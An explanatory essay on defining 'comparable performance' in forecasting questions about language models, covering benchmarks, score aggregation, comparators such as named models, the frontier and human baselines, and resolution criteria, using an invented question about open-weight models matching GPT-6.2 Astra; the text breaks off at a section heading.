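# Defining "performance" in forecasts about language models: benchmarks, coverage of fields and resolution criteria

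## What a claim about model performance leaves open

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can do or will be able to do. People often claim, for example, that a new language model is "comparable to" or "on par with" a famous one. That is usually good enough for conversation, but a forecast has to be more precise because someone will eventually have to judge whether it came true. Forecasters call it operationalisation when a writer replaces the vague claim with a measurement and a rule for interpreting it.

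Consider an invented question:

> By 31 December 2027, will an open-weight model have performance comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, is a closed model, meaning that its developer does not release the parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for users' hardest projects. The deadline looks generous by one measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier, and on 3 December 2026 put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. But the lag depends on which scores one counts.

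### The same scores, two answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and the score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which evaluates AI models for the US government, ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China. It compared the results with those of closed American models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

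| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hard hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to existing software) | 74% | 79% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (rewriting a tool in another programming language) | 44% | 60% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience (olympiad and PhD-level problems) | 74% | 72% |
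| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond (expert-level science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles from a non-public set) | 46% | 63% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% |

Two informed readers could understand the same results correctly and still disagree about whether DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.6. One could say it was, because it scored higher on four of nine benchmarks and came within a point on a fifth. The other could say it wasn't, because it fell 14 to 17 points short in hacking, porting software and abstract reasoning. The second reader could also cite CAISI's capability index, a single number estimated from scores on many benchmarks, which was 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 999 for Opus 4.6. A 200-point difference on this index means a threefold difference in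 the odds of solving a given task.

The developer's choice of benchmarks widened the disagreement. On the results DeepSeek published, its model was about level with closed models that were two months old, while on CAISI's results it was about level with one that was eight months old. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw results, which is a reason to trust its figure more, though it still selected which five fields to test. A similar disagreement arose in July over Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. But British and American government evaluators jointly tested its hacking skills and found it significantly below the most recent frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI,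 2026).

Even with an agreed list of benchmarks, someone has to decide how to combine the scores. A plain average of the nine results above gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 72% and Opus 4.6 77%, a gap of 5 points. Averaging within each field first, so that the three mathematics contests count as one result, widens the gap to 8 points. The word "comparable" does not specify whether either gap is small enough.

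Test conditions also affect scores. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, computing budget and scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) specified such conditions when it reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed comparably to the best models from four months before. It gave models 70 narrow hacking tasks, five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. The finding covers only one field, but another laboratory could check it.

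The choice of source alone can determine whether a new model counts as better than its predecessor. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gives GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 61 points each. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the newer model leads by 166 to 162 on the index of the research organisation Epoch AI.

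GPT-6.2 Astra is an uneven standard of comparison because it is stronger in some fields than in others. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overall but ahead in robotics and in building 3D scenes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank it first on a benchmark of eleven fields, from chip design to law, but call it bad at software engineering. An open-weight model could therefore match it in programming long before matching it in any other field.

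### How a forecasting question works

The writer of a forecasting question publishes it with resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding the outcome. Forecasters can enter and revise probabilities from the open date until the close date. Once the outcome is known, a resolver applies the criteria and declares Yes or No. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a large forecasting website, strongly discourage changes after the open date because people have by then made forecasts on the original wording, so the writer has to anticipate difficulties before the question opens.

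The last step is to score the forecast. The simplest score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a forecaster 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*) points, where *p* is the probability they gave to the outcome that happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0 points whatever the outcome. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the answer is Yes and loses 132 if it is No. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by entering the probability they believe. Someone who thinks Yes has an 80% chance can expect 28 points from entering 80% but only 21 from entering 90%.

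Vague wording makes this arithmetic misleading. Two forecasters might agree that by the end of 2027 some open-weight model will equal GPT-6.2 Astra in mathematics and science but trail it in hacking. If only one of them counts that as "comparable performance", that forecaster might enter 80% and the other 20%. When the question resolves, one of them loses 132 points despite not having been wrong about any model.

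### The clairvoyance test

Question writers have a standard test for whether an event is clearly defined. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, described it in 1988 as whether a clairvoyant could say if the event occurred. In his later teaching, the clairvoyant knows every event and measurable quantity but cannot use judgment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency, brought the test into question writing, and the forecasting site Metaculus now expects every question to pass it. One of the site's examples of a question that fails is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?"

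The missing judgment matters most for a claim about performance. Even if Howard's clairvoyant knew every score that every open-weight model will have achieved by 31 December 2027, they could not answer the question about GPT-6.2 Astra without being told what the models must be comparable at and how close they must be.

### Six ways to write a bad question

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be a bad question. In 2019 a group of forecasters released an open-source database of 76 questions about AI progress, along with a list of ways that earlier questions, including many of their own, had gone wrong. Their examples came from the AI of the time, but each fault has a counterpart in questions about language models.

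*Ambiguity* means that a term has several meanings. The answer to "Will Moonshot AI release Kimi K3 by 20 July 2026?" depends on whether "release" means launching the model, which Moonshot did on 16 July, or publishing its weights, which it planned to do by 27 July.

A rule is *underspecified* when it doesn't cover a case that could arise. The database's makers imagined a question that resolves Yes if a journal article finds speech recognition software better than human listeners. That rule doesn't cover an article that finds the software better in a few settings and worse in most. A question on whether Moonshot's published results will show Kimi K3 outperforming GPT-5.6 Sol has the same gap, because with 19 wins in 35, a resolver could defend either answer.

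A *spurious resolution* occurs when an outcome satisfies the wording of a forecast question but doesn't answer what its writer wanted to know. A writer who wants to know whether open-weight models have caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might use the criterion "matches GPT-5.5 on a published mathematics benchmark". DeepSeek V4 Pro has already met it, since CAISI recorded 96% for both models on PUMaC 2024. But GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead on CAISI's index, which gives it roughly twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

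Sometimes most of the uncertainty in a forecasting question comes from something nobody meant to ask about, a fault that has been called a *trivial pathway*. For example, the arrival of a superhuman player of the video game Angry Birds depended mainly on whether any capable team would bother to build one. The question "Will an open-weight model equal GPT-6.2 Astra's score on GDPx by the end of 2027?" has the same fault if only the benchmark's owners can run its 206 tasks, because a forecaster then has to think more about the owners' testing plans than about open-weight models.

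*Badly set parameters* make the answer obvious or uninteresting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A question on whether any model will pass 90% on either by 2027 would already be answered before it opened. Raising the threshold to 100% would not fix this, since one faulty task could then decide the answer. A question writer learns most from a threshold that informed people disagree about models reaching.

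The last fault is *bad incentives*, where forecasters can expect a better score by entering something other than what they believe. Questions with a deadline, such as "by 31 December 2027", are prone to this because they can resolve Yes early but No only at the deadline. Suppose that a question runs for ten months and can resolve Yes only at the end of the first month, and that the site averages each person's score over the months before resolution. The first month's forecast then makes up the whole score if the answer is Yes, but only a tenth of it if the answer is No. Someone who thinks the chances are even gets the best expected score by entering 91%. Metaculus prevents this by including the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close in the average, with a score of zero.

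Settling what a performance claim leaves open can take a lot of text, as one entry in the database shows. The question was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It could resolve Yes if there was a credible report of that score on a named set of problems, or if an expert council judged either that a competent laboratory could very probably build such a model or that a result on another benchmark was equally impressive. The makers rated the question as highly robust. They also admitted that a model may top a benchmark because it fits that benchmark closely, and so exaggerate progress in the field, and that they had no good solution to this problem.

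### What a precise criterion gives up

That weakness concerns the link between the criterion and the thing it stands for. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, had earlier put the requirement in two short formulas. Let *E* be the important event, or something very near it, and *Y* the meeting of the criterion. For an accurate indicator,

P(*Y* | *E*) ≈ 1 and P(not *Y* | not *E*) ≈ 1.

A good resolution criterion is almost certainly met if the event *E* has happened and almost certainly not met if it hasn't. Here *E* is the arrival of an open-weight model that can really do what GPT-6.2 Astra does. A criterion that depends on a test nobody runs fails the first condition, and one that requires only a tie on an easy mathematics contest fails the second.

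Suppose, for illustration, that *E* has a 50% chance of being true, and that the question resolves Yes 95% of the time when it is. If the question also resolves No 95% of the time when *E* is false, a Yes raises the probability of *E* to 95%. If it resolves No only 40% of the time when *E* is false, a Yes raises that probability to just 61%. In this second case, a well-calibrated forecaster would give the question about a 78% chance of resolving Yes, and anyone who read that figure as the probability of *E* would be far too confident. Nobody can measure these probabilities exactly, because *E* is the vague claim that the question writer set out to replace. To apply Dafoe's condition, the writer has to imagine how each half could fail.

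The two requirements, a clear answer and a meaningful one, are in tension. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, whose wording departs from their intent. One example is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules clearly required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, so when North Korea launched the missile but the department declined to confirm the details, the market resolved No. For such cases, Gil proposes tolerating some ambiguity and letting a trusted arbiter follow the spirit of the question, though forecasters must then predict the arbiter's decision.

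Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes the same tension as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Spanish bond yields make a good forecasting question but reveal little about whether the eurozone will survive. He proposes asking clusters of small questions that each bear a little on the large one. When the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that separate events might not add up to the thing of interest, Tetlock agreed and claimed only that they shift a debate toward one side. *Improving judgments of existential risk* also recommends a portfolio of questions. For language models, the obvious cluster has one question per field. It would be more informative than any single score, but a question that must resolve Yes or No would still need a rule for combining the answers into one verdict.

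### The question before any repairs

As first written, the question runs: "By 31 December 2027, will an open-weight model have performance comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra?" Before anyone can score a forecast on it, its writer has to fix:

- the comparator: GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI first released it, or whatever carries that name in 2027;
- the fields in which the two models must compete;
- the rule that turns scores from several fields into one verdict;
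- the margin, meaning the largest shortfall that still counts as comparable;
- the test conditions, from tools and attempts to computing budget;
- the source whose scores the resolver will use, and what happens if its benchmarks change;
- the date, and whether it applies to the release of the weights, the test or the publication of the score.

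## Choosing what the model is compared with

A comparator is whatever a model has to match. It can be a named model such as GPT-4, the best models of the day, or people. The choice can reverse the answer to a question. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed ones. If that lag holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra in about February 2027, and the question about it will resolve Yes ten months before the deadline. If the comparator is instead the best closed model on the deadline, the question will resolve No, because the open-weight model will still be 93 days behind. The eight-month lag that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro leads to the same two answers.

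### A named model

OpenAI used the name "GPT-4" for several models, so someone who wrote "comparable to GPT-4" could have meant any of them. The company launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and released an updated version under the same name that June. GPT-4 Turbo followed in November, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and GPT-4.1 in 2025.

The differences are large enough to decide how a question resolves. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 questions about pictures to people and to 20 models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than people who read the question first and then looked at the picture for as long as they liked, but GPT-4o-mini didn't. *Humains-Junior* (2025) claims "GPT-4o-level" factual accuracy for a small model, based on one benchmark, FACTS Grounding. On the benchmark's first 100 questions, GPT-4o scored 78% and GPT-4o-mini 67%. A model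 that scored 72% would fall below GPT-4o but above GPT-4o-mini, and neither comparison would measure its programming ability.

A newer model may not score better either. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-5 made larger errors on average than the older GPT-4.5 (0.81 against 0.68). So if a company withdraws the named model, a resolver can't assume that its successor would score at least as well.

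The comparator's score needs a date as well. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its index. In November, it described the new GPT-6.2 Sol, at 57 points, as on par with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's score had apparently fallen by about 4 points in eleven weeks, most likely because Artificial Analysis had revised the index. If a question writer had copied the 61 into a criterion in September, a model exactly as good as GPT-6 Astra would have failed it in November.

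The writer also has to say whether the comparator is the model alone or the product built around it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and outsiders can't easily separate them. They accept that a model will then seem more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as a person might with a calculator. The choice matters for open-weight models because people who download the weights don't get a finished product with them.

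A named model is the easiest comparator if its version and date are fixed, because it doesn't change and forecasters can try it before they commit to a probability. But the question becomes less interesting over time. Matching the original GPT-4 is unremarkable today, and people who asked about it in 2023 because it was the best model available would now choose a different comparator.

### The moving frontier

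"State of the art" has a clear meaning on a single benchmark, where it is the highest score any model has recorded. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has used the term this way in its recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. LEAP's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports panelists' predictions, made in late 2025, of the state-of-the-art score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Panelists did not have to predict which model would hold the record, and the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026.

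When a question covers several fields, different models hold the records. On Epoch AI's indexes in September 2026, Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics, with a record 170, but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. If "the frontier" means the best score in each field, it stood at 170 and 167, and neither model had reached both. If it means the best model overall, the answer depended on the source. GPT-6 Astra led by 2 points on Epoch's general index, while Artificial Analysis had Fable 5.1 ahead by 5.

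Developers' announcements aren't enough to establish which model is best. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as state-of-the-art in software engineering, among other fields, but Lee's figures contradict that. So does Artificial Analysis's coding agent index, where Fable 5.1 scored 70 and GPT-6 Astra 67.

A model can also have published scores before most people can use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying customers over the following days. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a case that arose during a survey. Panelists were predicting the length of the longest software tasks that a model would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May the evaluation organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's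 Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record could therefore have doubled or stayed the same, depending on whether previews counted. Models that a developer keeps entirely to itself are even harder to account for, because a resolver has no scores for them. A workable definition of the record is the highest score, in a named source, of any model that the general public could use on a stated date.

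The frontier is the natural comparison for anyone who wants to know about the gap between open-weight and closed models, such as a government deciding whether restrictions on closed models can work while open-weight models are close behind. It also stays current as models improve. However, the result depends on the developers of both kinds of model. If closed developers held back their best models for a year, open-weight models could catch up with the public frontier without having improved any faster. One remedy is to compare open-weight models with the best closed model available six months earlier. UK AISI made a similar comparison between GLM-5.2 and the best models from four months earlier.

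### People

Many claims compare AI with humans without specifying which humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies this as the decisive weakness of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that rest on outperforming people. If a claim does not define "human", whoever makes it can quietly choose a group that supports it.

Test conditions can change whether a model beats people, even when the group of people stays the same. Kang and colleagues recruited 153 participants and varied only how they saw each picture and when they saw the question. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 67% right. People who read the question first and looked at their own pace got 81%. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people under the first condition, but only six beat people under the second. Most benchmarks don't give readers enough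 information to spot this effect. Of 101 reports that introduced such benchmarks, 52 had no human score, and only one of the rest mentioned a time limit.

Longer tasks have the same problem on a scale of hours. *PaperBench* (2025) asked people and AI agents to replicate published AI research. OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since surpassed, led early on but made little progress after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still working to understand the paper, and pulled ahead after 24 hours. A question with an eight-hour limit would therefore have had a different winner from one with a 36-hour limit.

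A forecast also needs a rule for which tools the people in the comparison may use, especially now that so many professionals work with AI. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, gave its human experts the same computing budget, time and AI programmer as the systems under test. It barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the comparison isolated the skill in question. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) instead compared AI systems working alone with competition teams that combined human and AI work. This second comparison is closer to how people do their jobs, but its standard rises whenever the tools improve.

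#### Which people, and how good

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They would report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. This standard is sensible for abilities that most adults have, but less suitable for specialist tasks. Most adults have never designed a chip or drafted a merger agreement, so a model could beat the median adult at either and still be useless to an employer.

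Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to go further and use the whole world's population. They object that researchers tend to test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers, and then call the result human performance. On their scale, the difficulty of a question is

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*),

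where *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and *B* is a base that they estimate separately for each ability. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has level 2, and a question that one in a thousand can answer has level 3. That would put results from different tests on one scale. But nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the researchers ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that did take the tests. It would be hard to defend a disputed resolution on that basis.

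For work, professional standards are more useful. Suppose that on a test of contract drafting the median adult scores 15%, the median lawyer 60% and a lawyer at the 90th percentile 80%. A model that scores 70% has reached "human level" if the standard is the median adult or the median lawyer, but not if it is the lawyer at the 90th percentile.

| Standard | What a model shows by beating it | Main difficulty |
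|---|---|---|
| Median adult | It does better than half of the population | Tells an employer little about specialist work |
| Median professional | It does better than half of the people in that occupation | Needs willing practitioners in every occupation |
| 90th-percentile professional | It does better than nine in ten of them | Needs a large sample, since few people are near the line |

The last difficulty is that a small sample may include none of the best professionals. The chance that a random sample of ten includes nobody from the top tenth is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. With thirty, it is still 4%. The study of social norms could report that GPT-5 outperformed 99.1% of people because it ranked the model against 555 participants. Few studies of skilled work have nearly that many for a single task.

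Forecasters still need to define the standard when they compare a model with skilled people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) on the two collections of longer tasks. A model with a 60% success rate on those tasks would have beaten their average but fallen well short of a professional who always finishes the job, which is probably what many readers picture.

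#### One person or several

A group is usually harder to beat than one of its members. At least two experts attempted each task in *TasteVal*, and the best attempt is the expert baseline. If two experts each have an even chance of solving a task, and their successes are independent, at least one of them will solve it 75% of the time. Over many tasks, the baseline is therefore higher than either expert's own score. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "superforecaster-level" in forecasting has come to mean the combined prediction of several experts. A model could beat most of them individually and still fall short of that level.

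Whether a model is as good as a human team also depends on how good the team is. In the AgentDS competition, GPT-4o working alone finished near the median of 29 teams. Stronger AI agents did better, but the best teams were still well ahead of all of them.

#### What a human baseline should report

Recent guidance agrees that people and models should get the same tasks, instructions and scoring, and that the published result should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, also asks developers to state the uncertainty in the human score and any important differences between the human and model tests. If they compare the model with something other than the human average, they should explain why. Question writers have to settle these details before a forecasting question opens.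 Otherwise the resolver may have to choose between the median and the best participant, and that choice can determine the answer.

People are a good comparator when a forecast is meant to inform questions about jobs, because whether one model matches another may have little bearing on those questions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two highest on its index. That is one employer's standard, but under it an open-weight model could equal GPT-6.2 Astra and still not be good enough for Epoch to rely on.

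### Two definitions, 69 years apart

The best-known evidence that definitions change forecasts comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which is achieved "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". Both questions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

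The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Neither year is the median of the respondents' answers, though people often call them medians.

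The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, so someone with consistent beliefs would not predict full automation of occupations decades later. The same researchers' earlier surveys also had gaps, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the reason, but they point to two differences in design. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about full automation of occupations, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may well have brought the hardest cases to mind.

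The question format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave a year for each stated probability, and the other half gave a probability for each stated year. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Neither definition specifies which "human workers" the machines must beat, so some respondents may have pictured an average employee and others the best in the world.

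Grace and colleagues concede that if small changes in wording have such large effects, even the averaged answers may not be an accurate guide. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part, though they checked whether this had skewed the results and found no large effect. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a later review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training and the same data still reach very different dates. Their review also changes the survey's definition of full automation, describing it as requiring economic deployment, which the survey had explicitly told respondents to leave out.

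### The 90th-percentile milestone

In the eighth wave of its survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP settled much of what the older definitions had left open. Its definition of AGI has six parts:

| Part | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| System | "a commercially available AI system" | Unreleased models don't count |
| Human standard | "the 90th percentile professional human employee" | Beating the median professional isn't enough |
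| Date of the standard | "based on 2025 performance" | People can't raise the bar later, for example with better AI tools |
| Occupations | "every primarily non-physical occupation", "across all sectors" | A single exception prevents a Yes |
| Tasks | "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks" | People may stay ahead on a tenth of the tasks |
| Cost | "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" | The system can be more expensive than a person |

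Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. They then gave a year, assuming this happens. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 2047.

Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065, and would reach even odds between those years. Reporting 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not would therefore be a mistake.

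LEAP's experts gave a slightly later date for their milestone than the 2023 survey's 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. This is also surprising, because LEAP's milestone looks easier. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and permits five times the cost. LEAP's forecasts were also made two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. However, the two surveys had different respondents and formats, and forecasting what a panel will agree on differs slightly from forecasting what machines can do. The gap between the two dates therefore doesn't show how much the human standard matters.

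LEAP's definition is much more precise than "human-level AI", but it would be hard to apply by measurement. Nobody has a record of how a 90th-percentile accountant or translator performed in 2025, let alone one for every occupation. It is also unclear whether the standard is one employee who is better than 90% of colleagues overall or the 90th-percentile result on each separate task. The second is harder to beat, because few people are that good at every part of their job. LEAP relies on its panel's vote to avoid these problems, as it does for its question about scenarios of AI progress, whereas Metaculus' question on "weakly general AI" names particular tests. LEAP's own summary is also inconsistent, because a footnote describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of tasks. A panelist who had that version in mind would have had reason to choose a later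 year.

### The comparator for GPT-6.2 Astra

The question about open-weight models keeps its named comparator, GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026. Comparing with the frontier would make the answer depend on what closed developers release in 2027, and a human standard would require a new group of professionals in every field. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched alongside Astra for everyday work, doesn't count, and neither does any later model or update, even one with the same name. The scores to match are Astra's as of 31 December 2026, which gives independent evaluators six weeks to test the model. The matching scores must all come from one open-weight model, so the results of one model that is strong at programming and another that is strong at mathematics can't be combined.

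## Choosing benchmarks that cover many fields

GPT-6.2 Astra can write software, solve mathematical problems and draft contracts, and someone who asks for "comparable performance" without naming a field probably means performance on most of what it does. A score on one well-known benchmark would be the easiest criterion to write, but the question could then wrongly resolve Yes for a model that is much worse in other fields.

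### What one specialised task leaves out

Developers work hardest on the benchmarks that other people watch. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", where a developer prioritizes high scores while its models lag in the abilities those scores are meant to reflect. This can happen without bad faith. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that when many teams try to improve on the same benchmark, they gradually settle on techniques that suit it in particular.

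The problem may be worse for open-weight models. Epoch AI suggests that their developers, who have fewer resources, may concentrate on a few central fields such as coding and neglect many less central ones with great economic value. A coding benchmark would then make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch treats this as an open question, but CAISI's uneven results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with it.

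DeepMind's AlphaGo, an extreme case of narrow skill, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Language models are much more general, so a model's high score in one field is some evidence about its performance in others. The strength of that evidence depends on what the benchmarks sample and how closely their scores correlate.

### What the available benchmarks sample

| Benchmark | What it samples | Size | What the model produces |
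|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School, university and professional examinations in 57 subjects | About 14,000 questions | One of four options |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions in 14 subjects | About 12,000 questions | One of up to ten options |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialists' questions in more than 100 subjects | 2,500 questions | An option or a short answer |
| GDPval | Work from 44 occupations | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | A document, spreadsheet, slide deck or other file |
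| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 240 projects | The finished project |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | About 350 problems | An answer that a program can check |
| METR's time horizon, version 1.1 | Mostly software tasks | 228 tasks | A working solution |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors to a website ask | No fixed set | A reply that a visitor prefers to another model's |

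MMLU, an exam benchmark from 2020, is now mostly of historical interest. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a curve to its record scores and found that they level off at about 94%, too high for the benchmark to separate leading models. MMLU-Pro offers more wrong options per question, so a model that guesses gets about 10% instead of 25%. It also has different questions that demand more reasoning, so forecasters can't simply reuse a threshold written for one benchmark on the other. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models with scores on both and found that a 10-point lead on MMLU went with a lead of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. Humanity's Last Exam is harder still, but each of its questions has a short answer that the examiners already know.

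*Work samples.* OpenAI built GDPval from tasks that experienced professionals took from their own jobs. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index uses projects from freelancing platforms, and people grade the AI's work against what a human delivered. Both resemble a job much more than an exam does, but they still give the model a defined assignment. Epoch AI distinguishes such tasks from messy, open-ended jobs and reports that people who use AI for work mostly use it for only part of a task. Human grading is also slow and expensive, so a resolver may find no score for a new open-weight model.

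FrontierMath measures performance in detail, but only in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier is strong evidence about the model's ability in mathematics but very weak evidence about its ability in contract law. MirrorCode, on which models write large software packages from scratch, is also limited to one field.

Chatbot Arena is a preference leaderboard. Visitors type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Coverage is wide, but nobody controls the mix of requests, and people can prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Costa says the ratings measure perceived usefulness among a changing population of requests. Developers can also influence the ratings. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language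 model evaluations*, cites evidence that selective reporting of commercial models' results has distorted the comparisons.

#### METR's time horizon

METR's measure needs more explanation because forecasters use it so often. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then tests a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simplified form,

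P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is eight hours and *k* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance only on tasks that take a person two hours or less, so a forecast about "the time horizon" has to say which success rate it means.

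The hours are human working time, not the time the model takes. They apply only to tasks like the ones METR sampled, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work in any office. The ADeLe Team argues that task length helps predict success but that a single dimension explains too little, though the team has an interest in promoting its own method, which rates test questions on 18 separate abilities. Still, in August 2026 Epoch AI also described METR's measure as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models.

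Coverage is a bigger obstacle for the question about GPT-6.2 Astra. Costa assembled a record of 62 notable systems and found a METR horizon for 26 of the 27 closed ones and none of the 35 open-weight ones. The sample isn't a complete list of releases, but a criterion that used the horizon could easily become a bet on whether METR will test an open-weight model. Revisions to the benchmark are also a problem, because among seven systems that Costa could compare, a doubling of the horizon on version 1.0 corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on version 1.1.

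### Fifty-seven subjects, one kind of question

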